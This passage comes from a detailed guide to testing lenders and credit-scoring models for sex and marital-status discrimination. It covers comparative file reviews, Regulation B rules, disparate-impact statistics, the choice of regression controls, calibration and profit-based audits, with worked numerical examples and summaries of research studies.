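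British law is stricter about inputs that match a protected trait exactly. Courts have treated pregnancy as equivalent to being female, and a state pension age that differed for men and women as equivalent to sex. A lender that lowered scores for pregnancy could therefore commit direct discrimination even if it had no wish to harm women, and it could not defend the practice as justified. An input that only correlates with sex, such as job tenure, would have to be challenged as indirect discrimination.

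### Comparing the files of similar applicants

In a comparative file review, examiners look for applicants with similar finances whom the lender treated differently. The method is most useful where staff can intervene, because a fully automated model will usually give nearly identical applicants nearly identical scores, while an underwriter may phone one applicant for an explanation and refuse the other without calling.

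When a complaint alleges discrimination against women, the interagency procedures call for examiners to take two samples from the previous 12 months, one of women the lender refused and one of men it approved. The FDIC tells examiners to include every exception and override for the product under review. From these samples, they pick out the "marginal" files, those of applicants who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified.

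A refusal counts as marginal if, for example, the applicant nearly met the requirement or another underwriter might reasonably have accepted her explanation for a break in employment. It may also be marginal if the lender could easily have solved the problem. The FDIC gives the example of an applicant whose debt payments take 50 percent of income, above the 36 percent guideline, but who mentioned part-time earnings that the lender did not count. Marginal approvals include those in which staff waived a requirement or helped the applicant qualify.

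Examiners enter each file in a spreadsheet, with the applicant's finances, the outcome, the reasons given and any help from staff. Two rows might look like this, for a lender with a cut-off of 660:

| | Daniel | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 652 | 654 |
| Income | $58,000 | $59,000 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 37% | 36% |
| Late payments in two years | One | One |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 9 months |
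| Gap before that job | 7 months, after a layoff | 7 months, caring for a baby |
| What staff did | Phoned him, accepted his explanation and approved the loan | Refused the loan for short employment, without phoning |

A low-side override is the approval of an applicant who scored below the lender's cut-off. FDIC examiners check whether the reasons for such overrides also apply to women with equal or higher scores whom the lender refused. For example, if an underwriter approved Daniel below the cut-off but refused Maria, who scored two points higher and had a similar explanation for her gap, the lender has to explain why it treated them differently.

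The test also works in the other direction. If a gap in employment led an underwriter to refuse a woman who scored 690, examiners look for men with scores of 690 or less whom the lender approved despite a similar gap.

The lender may have a good explanation, such as that Daniel had been a customer for ten years. The FDIC would ask for evidence that long relationships have also helped women. If the lender says that two underwriters handled the files and one was stricter, it should be able to show that the strict one also refused men and the lenient one also approved women. The lender may say the decisions were close calls, which is acceptable if the applicants have different strengths and weaknesses, but not if they are identical. Examiners are sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless it is based on a specific fact.

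Examiners accept some of a lender's explanations for treating similar applicants differently even though they sound unfair, such as that the bank made an exception for a relative of an important customer or that an employee made a reasonable mistake about the rules. If an explanation depends on something missing from the file, such as what an applicant said on the phone, examiners can seek permission to ask the applicant.

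One pair of similar files with different outcomes is enough to require an explanation, but a pattern is much harder to justify. Suppose underwriters approved 30 of the 60 men who scored between 640 and 659, but only 12 of the 60 women. If the two groups had equal chances of approval, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The investigator would still have to check that the men didn't have stronger files. Even if the model never used sex as an input, its cut-off would have determined which applicants the underwriters judged.

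### Regulation B's rules on marital status

Regulation B also has specific rules that protect married, single and divorced applicants. Some prohibit a practice outright, so an investigator may be able to establish a violation from one file or one screen of the application form. Many violations of these rules come from faults in the software around the model.

| Rule | Fault that would breach it |
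|---|---|
| The lender must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards | A lower limit or separate scorecard for single people |
| It may not treat joint applicants differently because they are, or are not, married | Software that adds both incomes for spouses but counts only the larger one for an unmarried couple |
| It may not require a spouse's signature if the applicant qualifies alone | A form that demands the husband's signature whenever a woman selects "married" |
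| If she needs a co-signer, it may not insist on her spouse | A menu that offers "spouse" as the only co-signer |
| It may not discount income for being part-time | A payslip reader that rejects anyone working under 35 hours a week |
| If she relies on alimony or child support, it must count payments likely to arrive consistently | Bank-statement software that counts only wages as income |
| If it considers credit history, it must include available records of accounts that both spouses may use or are liable for | A data feed that drops every account on which she is an authorised user |
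| At her request, it must consider an account in a spouse's or former spouse's name that reflects her own creditworthiness | An online process with no way to submit the account |
| It may not close an account or change its terms just because she marries or divorces | A change of surname that triggers a lower limit |

The rule on signatures has exceptions. When a loan is secured on a house that a couple own together, the lender may need the husband to sign the document that gives it a claim on the house. That does not entitle the lender to make him personally liable for the debt if his wife qualifies alone. Exceptions also apply to some unsecured loans when the applicant relies on jointly owned property, or lives in a community property state and lacks the power to commit enough of the couple's property. An investigator therefore has to check whether the husband signed anything and, if so,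 which document.

The rule on joint applicants is one of the easier ones to test, because lenders are allowed to ask about marital status on a joint application. The investigator can submit the same two incomes and debts through a test copy of the system, once as a married couple and once as an unmarried one. The lender should offer both couples the same amount on the same terms unless another law requires a difference.

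Investigators need to take more care with income, because a woman who receives $900 a month in child support may legally leave it off her application, and the lender isn't at fault for not counting it. If she listed the payments and asked the lender to count them, the investigator should compare the income on her form with the figure entered into the model. If the $900 is missing, the lender needs to show that someone judged the payments unreliable. If the software had no category for them, the lender probably broke the rule, even if its model predicts default well.

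## Measuring unequal outcomes for disparate impact

A lender can obey all of those rules and still approve fewer women than men. To test for disparate impact, an investigator measures the difference in outcomes and then works out which part of the lender's process produced it. These measurements matter most where the law doesn't require proof of intent, but a federal regulator can also use them as a reason to look for deliberate discrimination. Adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method rather than a legal theory, as the law firm Ogletree points out about job discrimination.

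### Approvals, scores, limits and prices

The usual measure for approvals is the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the group thought to be harmed divided by that of the comparison group. If a lender approves 54 percent of women and 60 percent of men, the ratio is 0.90.

That ratio describes the model at one cut-off. To compare the scores themselves, investigators use the standardised mean difference:

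$$d = \frac{\text{women's average score} - \text{men's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Suppose men average 700 and women 685, with a standard deviation of 60 in each group. Then $d$ is −0.25, so the average woman scores a quarter of a standard deviation below the average man. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the adverse impact ratio depends heavily on where the lender puts the cut-off:

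| Cut-off | Men approved | Women approved | Adverse impact ratio | Women's refusal rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| 700 | 50.0% | 40.1% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 760 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 0.67 | 1.06 |

At the lowest cut-off, the approval ratio looks mild, yet women are 43 percent more likely than men to be refused. At the highest, the approval ratio looks severe and the refusal ratio looks mild. Because the ratios change with the cut-off even when the model does not, an investigator should report both groups' approval rates and not just a ratio. *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023), a guide from the consultancy Charles River Associates, also lists comparisons of the whole distribution of scores. An investigator who plots the share of each group below every score can read off the approval gap at any cut-off, which helps if the lender changed its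 cut-off during the period.

Credit limits are harder to average because a few very large ones can dominate. A common solution is to fit a regression to the logarithm of the limit:

$$\ln(\text{limit}_i) = a + b \times \text{woman}_i + c_1x_{i1} + \dots + c_nx_{in} + \text{error}_i$$

Here $\text{woman}_i$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the $x$ terms are other factors, such as income, that the investigator holds constant. The percentage difference in limits is $e^b - 1$, so a $b$ of −0.105 means women's limits are about 10 percent lower. For interest rates, a regression of the rate itself gives the gap in percentage points.

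Refused applicants have no credit limit or interest rate, so these regressions cover only approved applicants, and the investigator has to analyse approvals separately. *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014) describes a logistic regression that predicts refusals and includes an indicator for the applicant's group. Its result is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities. If a lender refuses 46 percent of women and 40 percent of men, women's odds of refusal are 1.28 times men's, but women are only 1.15 times as likely to be refused.

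### Statistical and practical significance

Suppose 10,000 men and 8,000 women apply for a credit card, and the lender approves 6,000 of the men and 4,320 of the women. The approval rates are 60 and 54 percent, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.90.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap of six percentage points, the investigator calculates its standard error. This is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if women and men were equally likely to get the card. With an overall approval rate of $p = 10{,}320/18{,}000 = 0.573$, it is

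$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{8{,}000}\right)} = 0.0074$$

or about 0.74 percentage points. The gap is therefore about eight standard errors. By convention, statisticians call a gap significant if it exceeds about two standard errors, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. A gap of eight standard errors is almost certainly not chance.

Practical significance is how much the gap matters to applicants. If the lender had approved women at the men's rate, 480 more women would have received a card, which is a substantial number. But in a very large sample, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. With a million applicants of each sex and approval rates near 50 percent, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors, although the adverse impact ratio would be above 0.99.

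Price gaps are easier to judge in dollars. Raising the interest rate on a three-year, $10,000 loan from 12 to 12.4 percent costs the borrower about $69 in total. Skanderson and Ritter also suggest checking whether a difference in scores changes any outcome. If women score ten points lower than men but nearly everyone is far above the cut-off, the difference may affect few approvals, but it could still raise women's interest rates or send more of them to manual review.

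US courts have not agreed on how large a gap must be to count as evidence of disparate impact. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), an employment case, an appeals court found initial evidence of disparate impact where selection rates differed by 1 percent. In *Frazier v. Garrison* (1993), another appeals court dismissed a difference of 4.5 percent as trivial. An investigator should therefore report the size of the gap and its margin of error, as well as whether it is statistically significant.

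### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from hiring. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference could still count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers.

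The example shows why the exceptions are needed. Its ratio of 0.90 is well above four-fifths, but the gap is real and affects hundreds of women. Suppose a small lender approves 8 of 10 men and 6 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but the gap is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The rule's official standing is also weakening. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, concluded that the 1978 guidelines, then still in effect, were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions based on race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. None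 of this directly changes credit law, which never adopted the rule as a legal threshold.

Lenders still use it to decide when to look further. The newsletter Open Banker reports that many flag a model when its ratio falls below 80 or 90 percent. The example's ratio of 90 percent is above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Researchers use the figure too. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) report whether their ratios fall between 0.8 and 1.25, but only as a reference point, because they consider the published criticisms of the rule serious.

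Federal regulators have not set a clear standard for measuring disparate impact in lending models. Skanderson and Ritter noted in 2014 that no agency had published guidance on how to test a scoring model for disparate impact, or on how large an impact had to be to raise concern. More than a decade later, a lawyer interviewed by Black and colleagues still complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance". So when a lender says its model "passed", an investigator can conclude little without knowing which measure and threshold the lender used.

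### Splitting the applicants by credit history

Suppose the lender in the example replies that it never considers sex and that the gap comes from credit histories. It sorts applicants into a strong band and a weak band, and supplies these figures:

| Credit history | Men | Men approved | Women | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6,000 | 4,800 (80%) | 3,840 | 3,072 (80%) |
| Weak | 4,000 | 1,200 (30%) | 4,160 | 1,248 (30%) |
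| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 8,000 | 4,320 (54%) |

Within each band, women and men have the same approval rate. The overall gap arises because 60 percent of men but only 48 percent of women are in the strong band, where the approval rate is 50 percentage points higher. This 12-point difference lowers women's overall approval rate relative to men's by 0.12 × 50 = 6 points, which is the entire gap.

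This is good evidence against one kind of disparate treatment. If underwriters had been harsher on women than on men with similar histories, a gap would probably have remained within the bands. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the bands are broad. If women in the weak band had higher incomes than the men in it, equal approval rates would mean the lender had held the women to a higher standard.

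The lender cannot rebut a complaint about disparate impact with these figures, because the band may itself be the neutral rule that the applicant is challenging. On its own, the rule has a larger effect than the approval rates suggest, since women reach the strong band at only 0.80 times the rate of men. The investigator needs to know how the lender defines "strong". A definition based on missed payments would be fairly easy to defend. If the lender instead requires five years of accounts in the applicant's sole name, many women who shared accounts with their husbands will fall into the weak band however reliably they paid.

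Lenders often use separate scorecards for different groups of customers, such as people with long and short credit histories. Skanderson and Ritter recommend testing each scorecard and the variables that determine which one an applicant gets. An investigator who tested only the scorecards could find no gap between men and women on either one, and miss that the lender sends more women to the stricter one.

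The band also helps identify the practice behind the gap, as US law requires. In *Wards Cove* (1989), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused a statistical imbalance, not just show that the imbalance exists. Congress later overrode another part of the decision but left this requirement in place. An applicant who pointed only to the gap of six percentage points might lose, but would have a much better case if they could show that the definition of a strong history caused it. A single cause may be hard to isolate in a complex model, where one input may lower women's scores while another raises them. Skanderson and Ritter therefore advise measuring the effect of the whole model as well as that of individual inputs.

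### Which factors to adjust for

Splitting applicants into bands is a simple way to adjust for one factor. Regression adjusts for many factors at once, and its result depends on which ones the investigator includes.

Leaving out a relevant factor can create a misleading gap, as when an underwriter treats women and men alike but the investigator ignores their credit histories. It can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose 80 percent of women and 60 percent of men have no missed payments, and underwriters treat women more harshly:

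| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 80% | 70% |
| Missed payments | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% |

Women are approved ten percentage points less often than men with the same payment record, but they have better records overall, so the two groups' overall approval rates are equal and the adverse impact ratio is exactly 1.00. An investigator who checked only the overall rates would find no disparity and close the case.

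Adjusting for too many variables can hide the disparity an investigator is looking for. Suppose a lender's identity check counts against anyone whose older accounts are under a different surname, which is true of 40 percent of women and 5 percent of men. The lender approves 60 percent of applicants whose surnames match and 40 percent of those whose surnames don't. Overall, it approves 52 percent of women and 59 percent of men. If the investigator adds "surname mismatch" to the regression, the gap disappears, because the lender approves women and men at the same rate within each group. But the mismatch caused the gap, and it is a proxy for being a woman who changed her name on marriage.

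An investigator testing for disparate treatment by underwriters should therefore adjust for the legitimate factors the underwriters considered. When testing for disparate impact, the investigator should not adjust for the rule under challenge or anything the lender calculates from it.

| Factor | When testing underwriters for disparate treatment | When testing the model for disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
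| Missed payments | Adjust | Adjust, unless the complaint is about how the lender counts them |
| Credit-history band | Adjust | Report the gap with and without it |
| Surname mismatch | Adjust only if the lender can explain why it matters | Do not adjust |
| The model's own score | Adjust | Do not adjust, because the score is what is being tested |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the score looks like a convenient summary of an applicant's finances. Kanziga and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared groups within categories derived from their own model's output. They warned readers not to treat those comparisons as measures of fairness within a category, because the model's output had partly determined who was in it.

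The investigator has to use judgment in choosing the controls, and the parties will probably disagree about them. A lender has reason to propose many controls and a complainant few. It helps to publish the results in steps, starting with the raw gap and adding one group of factors at a time. If a gap in credit limits of 15 percent falls to 12 percent after adjusting for income and to 1 percent after also adjusting for length of credit history, the parties can focus on whether the lender is entitled to rely on length of history. When factors overlap, the order in which they are added affects how much of the gap each appears to explain, so the investigator should also try adding length of history first.

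### What regression can find in a model that ignores sex

Suppose a fully automated model uses 40 inputs, none of them sex, and the investigator runs a regression on all 40 plus the applicant's sex. The regression should show no effect of sex, because applicants with identical inputs get identical scores. Coots and colleagues make this point about audits of online lenders, and say such a result is correct but of limited use. A lender could present it as proof of fairness even if one of the 40 inputs was the surname check.

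Sometimes the regression finds an effect anyway. The model may have an input that the lender did not disclose, or staff may have changed some of the decisions. The regression may also have the wrong functional form. For example, if the model gives no extra credit for income above $80,000 but the regression gives every additional dollar equal weight, the regression will predict some scores badly. Where women and men have different incomes, the coefficient for sex can then include part of that error. The investigator can avoid this problem by rerunning the lender's actual model on the stored inputs and checking that it reproduces every score.

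Regression is more useful for decisions in which people had some discretion. Skanderson and Ritter recommend analyzing these separately from automatic decisions, which are often so numerous that they hide any difference in how staff behaved. Suppose a lender decides 95 percent of applications automatically, and underwriters approve women ten percentage points less often than similar men. In the combined data, the gap is only about half a point.

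The same approach works for credit limits. If staff can adjust the limit the system proposes, the investigator can compare how often they raise, lower or keep it for women and for men, and how large the changes are.

A significant coefficient is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove discrimination. An underwriter may forgive an old bankruptcy if the applicant has since rebuilt her credit, or worry about a late payment only when debts are high relative to income, and a regression can't easily capture all such judgments. Skanderson and Ritter suggest using the regression to choose files for a comparative review. The investigator picks out women who were refused despite a low predicted chance of refusal, and men who were approved despite a high one.

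A regression that finds a gap also does not show whether the women the lender refused would have repaid. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) criticise fair lending practice for focusing on approval rates and interest rates while neglecting how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. Measuring that accuracy requires data on defaults or profits as well as on lending decisions.

### People missing from the approval rate

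An approval rate depends on who counts as an applicant. Some people withdraw before the lender decides, perhaps because an employee has told them they are unlikely to qualify. Suppose in the credit card example another 300 men and 700 women withdrew. If the investigator counts them as not approved, the approval rates fall to 58.3 percent for men and 49.7 percent for women, and the adverse impact ratio drops from 0.90 to 0.85. Some may have just changed their minds, so it makes sense to calculate the ratio both ways and ask a sample of them why they withdrew.

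An approved applicant who is offered a high interest rate may borrow elsewhere, and then she won't appear in the lender's loan data. If women receive worse offers and turn more of them down, a comparison of accepted loans will understate the gap in prices. The investigator should therefore ask for every offer the lender made. Coots and colleagues obtained application data that included loans the lender approved but the applicant did not take.

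People who never applied are the hardest to count. Card issuers often choose whom to invite, using credit bureau data and models that predict who will respond and who will be profitable. Suppose 50,000 men and 50,000 women meet a lender's basic requirements, and it sends offers to 20,000 of the men and 12,000 of the women. It then approves 70 percent of the men who reply and 70 percent of the women. The adverse impact ratio for approvals is 1.00, but women were only 60 percent as likely as men to get an offer.

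To measure unequal outcomes, Skanderson and Ritter compare the people who received an offer with a baseline population of potential customers. The baseline should leave out people who could never qualify, such as minors or those outside the lender's market. It is less clear whether to leave out people who fail the lender's credit requirements. If staff sometimes waive a requirement, Skanderson and Ritter would keep those people in the baseline, so that the test includes the effect of the requirement.

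It is uncertain whether a gap in mailed offers breaks federal law. ECOA mostly protects people who have applied. Regulation B forbids lenders from discouraging prospective applicants on a prohibited basis, but the interagency examination procedures state that choosing whom to solicit, even on a prohibited basis, does not violate ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule also changed the discouragement provisions. Comparing mailed offers may still help an investigator understand why so few women applied.

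### Small samples and repeated tests

A small lender may not have enough applicants for a reliable comparison. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the approval rates are again 60 and 54 percent, the gap is less than one standard error. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap, runs from an approval rate for women about 20 percentage points lower than men's to one about 8 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with a very large difference, even though a lender might describe the result as "no significant difference". To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of six points, the investigator would need about 1,100 applicants of each sex. Errors in name-based estimates of sex usually raise that number.

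When a sample is small, investigators can combine data from several months or offices, provided the same model and policies applied throughout. They can also merge small categories, as Kanziga and colleagues did when they reduced several levels of education to two. The researchers also estimated their margins of error by bootstrapping. They drew applicants at random from the data, allowing repeats, recalculated the result, and did this 500 times, then took the range that contained the middle 95 percent of the results. Bootstrapping works for ratios and other measures that lack a simple formula, but it can't make up for a sample with only a dozen women, where comparing individual files is likely to be more useful.

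With a large lender, an investigator can split the data by product, state, month and office until something looks suspicious. If the lender treats everyone equally and the investigator runs 20 independent tests, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level. A simple correction divides that 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap then has to exceed about three standard errors instead of two, and the gap of eight standard errors in the example still easily does. A better approach is to choose the main comparison in advance, based on the complaint, and check any unexpected finding against data from another period. Kanziga and colleagues did not correct for the number of groups they compared, but they said so and described those results as exploratory.

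A lender can use the same arithmetic to make a gap look statistically insignificant. Suppose it divides the 18,000 applicants from the example evenly among 50 offices, each with 200 men and 160 women. A gap of six percentage points in one office is only 1.1 standard errors, so the lender could truthfully report that most of its offices show no significant difference. An investigator who suspects this can check the direction of the gaps. If the offices treated women and men alike, women would do worse in about half of them, so it would be hard to explain by chance if they did worse in 40 of the 50.

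### Splitting by sex and marital status together

Testing sex and marital status separately can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose 1,000 people in each of four groups apply:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Single | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Women and men have the same overall approval rate, as do married and single people, so both adverse impact ratios are 1.00. But married women are approved ten percentage points less often than married men, a gap of more than four standard errors, while single women are approved ten points more often than single men. The investigator can look for this pattern by adding a term to a regression that equals 1 only for married women. The term's coefficient measures how much the gap between women and men changes with marriage, which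 here is 20 points.

Comparing married women with married men tests for sex discrimination, and comparing married women with single women tests for discrimination by marital status. In Great Britain, only the first comparison would support a legal claim.

Lenders are unlikely to have done this analysis. An engineer told Black and colleagues that fair lending tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, and that firms had little interest in working out how to test other traits because regulators seemed satisfied. Most lenders also lack the data. If a regulator orders a survey and receives 1,000 replies, split equally among the four groups, each group has 250 people. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then about 4.4 percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be statistically significant but a six-point gap would not.

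## Checking whether the score is equally accurate for women and men

An investigator compares the model's predictions with borrowers' later repayment records, because a gap in approvals between women and men does not show whether the predictions were inaccurate. Women at a particular lender may default more often than men, or the model may overstate the risk of women who would have repaid.

### Predicted and actual defaults

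A credit model is calibrated for women if, among women who get the same prediction, the share who default matches that prediction:

$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{prediction} = p,\ \text{woman}) = p$$

The investigator checks this for men in the same way, by sorting past borrowers into bands of predicted risk and counting the defaults. Suppose a lender has 2,000 men and 2,000 women in each of three bands:

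| Predicted chance of default | Predicted defaults, each sex | Actual defaults, men | Actual defaults, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80 | 81 | 66 |
| 8% | 160 | 158 | 130 |
| 12% | 240 | 243 | 198 |
| All | 480 | 482 | 394 |

The model's predictions for men were almost exactly right, but it predicted 86 more defaults among women than occurred, about 22 percent too many. The standard error of the women's total is about 21 defaults, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In the 4 percent band alone, the difference of 14 defaults is only 1.6 standard errors, so an investigator whose data include few defaults should combine bands.

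If the lender stored only a score such as 680, the investigator can compare women's and men's default rates at the same score. The loans must be old enough for some borrowers to have defaulted. A borrower may default as late as the third year of a three-year loan, but a US lender has to keep application records for only 25 months. The investigator can use missed payments in the first year instead, as long as the definition is the same for both sexes.

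A lender can wrongly refuse an applicant when the model overstates her risk. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent, and the model predicts 11 percent for a woman whose true risk is 9 percent. The lender refuses her but approves a man with the same true risk, because the model predicts his risk correctly.

It can also raise the price of a loan. Take a one-year loan that the borrower repays in a single payment, with nothing recovered after a default. To earn a target return on average, the lender must charge

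$$\text{interest rate} = \frac{1 + \text{target return}}{1 - p} - 1$$

A lender targeting a 5 percent return charged 14.1 percent interest to borrowers in the band with a predicted default risk of 8 percent. But only 6.5 percent of the women in that band defaulted, so a rate of 12.3 percent would have met the target. The women paid 1.8 percentage points too much, and the lender earned 6.7 percent on their loans instead of 5.

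### How a model that ignores sex overstates women's risk

Suppose that among applicants with identical inputs, 10 percent of men and 8 percent of women default. A model that doesn't use sex as an input has to give them all the same prediction, which will be close to the group's average default rate. If 80 percent of past borrowers with these inputs were men, that average is 9.6 percent, which is 1.6 points too high for the women and 0.4 points too low for the men.

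In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (2019), Andreeva and Matuszyk measured how including gender in a lending model affects refusals, using about 79,000 car loans that a European bank made from 2003 to 2009. Women held 27 percent of the loans and defaulted less often than men. The researchers built one logistic regression with gender and another without it, then simulated a lender that rejects 60 percent of unmarried customers. The model without gender rejected 54 percent of the women and 65 percent of the men, while the model with gender rejected 45 percent of the women and 71 percent of the men.

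Yet the two models were equally good at telling defaulters from other borrowers, both with an AUC of 0.89 on loans held back for testing. A lender that checks only its model's overall accuracy would not notice that many single women were denied loans because the model left out gender.

In the same data, marital status, which this bank's model used as an input, predicted default differently for men and women. Being single multiplied the odds of default by about 5.4 among men but only 2.3 among women, compared with being married or having no recorded status. The model without gender used a factor of 4.3 for everyone, so it probably exaggerated how much riskier single women were than married women. US lenders are not allowed to use marital status in scoring, but other inputs can carry some of the same information. An investigator with enough data should therefore check calibration separately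 for single and married women.

### Why default rates among borrowers can mislead

A simpler test compares the default rates of all women and all men who got loans. Even if women borrowers are lower risk on average, that doesn't prove they faced a higher bar for approval. FinDev Gateway's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024), a guide for lenders, wrongly treats lower average risk as proof of a higher bar.

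Suppose a lender predicts everyone's risk perfectly and approves all applicants below 10 percent:

| True risk | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 800 | 400 |
| 9% | 200 | 600 |
| Average default rate | 4.2% | 6.6% |

The lender applied the same cut-off to everyone, but men default more because more of them are close to it. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. An average default rate includes safe borrowers whom any lender would approve, while a higher bar for women would affect only those near the cut-off. Equal default rates can also hide a higher bar for women. A lender could refuse women with a default risk above 7 percent and men with a risk above 10 percent, and still have equal default rates if most of its women borrowers were just under 7 percent and its men were spread more widely.

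Calibration avoids this problem by comparing women and men with the same prediction, but it requires the lender's predictions. It also covers only people who got loans, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay. The investigator may be able to see from credit bureau records how refused women repaid other lenders, but the women who found credit elsewhere are probably safer borrowers than those who did not.

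### Comparing profits instead

A profit test needs only the borrowers' sex and the payments on each loan. If a lender prices risk accurately, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay offsets their extra defaults. In the example above, with a target return of 5 percent, borrowers with a 3 percent risk would pay 8.2 percent interest and those with a 9 percent risk would pay 15.4 percent. The lender would earn 5 percent on loans to women and on loans to men, despite their different default rates. A higher return on women's loans would suggest that the lender had charged women too much for their risk.

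The profit test works only if the interest rate varies with risk. If the lender charged everybody 15 percent, it would earn about 10.2 percent on the women and 7.4 percent on the men, even though it had judged every applicant's risk correctly. The test would then have the same flaw as comparing default rates.

### The audit of an online lender

Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, applied the profit test to a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every monthly payment. For each sex, they added up the payments in each month and calculated the internal rate of return, the rate $r$ that solves

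$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} = 0$$

where $C_0$ is the money lent, counted as negative, and each later $C_t$ is what borrowers paid back in period $t$.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return to the lender | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Default rate | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Average annual percentage rate | 19.6% | 19.7% |

Women paid almost the same rates as men and defaulted less. The difference in returns is modest for any one borrower. If the lender had cut the rate on a typical $9,400 loan to a woman by 0.8 percentage points, she would have saved about $140 over three years.

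The lender's aversion to risk does not seem to explain why women's loans earned more. Like many lenders, the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Its target returns were higher for men, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to them, so risk aversion should have made men's loans more profitable.

The researchers then looked for an error in the risk model. The lender withheld its own score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender, and tested it on loans not used in training. The substitute was well calibrated for men but slightly overstated women's risk. To see whether the lender's real model had the same fault, they compared women and men who paid the same rate, since the rate should rise with the lender's estimate of risk. At a given rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men. A regulator could repeat this check without seeing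 the score, because lenders usually have the rate and repayment record for every loan.

Women's loans could also have been more profitable because men shopped around and accepted only good offers, while women took whatever they got. In that case, the offers themselves could have been equally fair. In a second set of data, covering 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, approved women accepted 15.4 percent of the time and approved men 13.8 percent. The researchers estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and women's loans still earned more. This check is weaker than the others because it uses returns from people who took loans to predict returns from people who did not.

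Coots and colleagues added race and gender together to their substitute model, which calibrated it for both sexes. In a simulation, women's approval rate rose by 1.5 percentage points and men's fell by 0.5 points. Men's average interest rate rose by 0.3 points, while women's hardly changed, perhaps because the additional women approved were relatively risky and paid high rates. Because race and gender were added together, the simulation can't show what adding gender alone would have done.

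The evidence that this lender overcharged women is fairly strong, because the returns and the default rates at equal prices both support this conclusion. But the platform inferred sex from first names and could not do so for 17 percent of borrowers, who defaulted more often than either women or men. Errors in the sex inferred for the others probably made the measured difference too small. The loans also ran through the pandemic, so the returns partly reflect events that nobody could have priced in 2019.

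The test also covers only pricing. A lender could turn away half of all qualified women at random, charge the rest a fair rate, and still show equal profits on loans to women and men. The test is therefore little help to a woman who complains about a refusal, although a finding that women were overcharged would hint that the same model may have overstated her risk too.

### Other evidence from 2025

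Two other studies looked for the same error using default data. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes work by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang on US subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. After the researchers adjusted for payment history, debts and length of credit history, women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than men's. At the same score, women generally defaulted as often as men or less often. Only the cases where women defaulted less often are evidence that the score overstated their risk. For most types of loan, the scores were also slightly better at identifying future defaulters among men than among women.

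*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) covers 9,707 loans from a Lithuanian peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to one another. Men's odds of default were 37 percent higher than those of women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan amount, but their interest rates were not significantly different. Women defaulted less often than men at nearly every interest rate. There may have been very few borrowers at some rates, since at 23 percent no women defaulted and 14 percent of men did.

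All three studies suggest that lenders tend to overstate women's risk, but an investigator shouldn't assume that every lender does. The Lithuanian paper also cites research on a Chinese platform that found no significant difference between women's and men's defaults. A model can also err in favour of a group the law protects. The online lender earned lower returns on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to others, apparently because its model understated Black borrowers' risk.

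### An earlier simulation of different laws

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the law keeps gender out of a lending model. They used data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, on more than 300,000 borrowers in a country that allows lenders to use gender. They built models under three kinds of rules. The first let the lender use gender freely, as in Singapore. The second let it collect gender but not use it in individual decisions, as in the European Union. The third banned both collection and use, as US law generally does outside mortgages.

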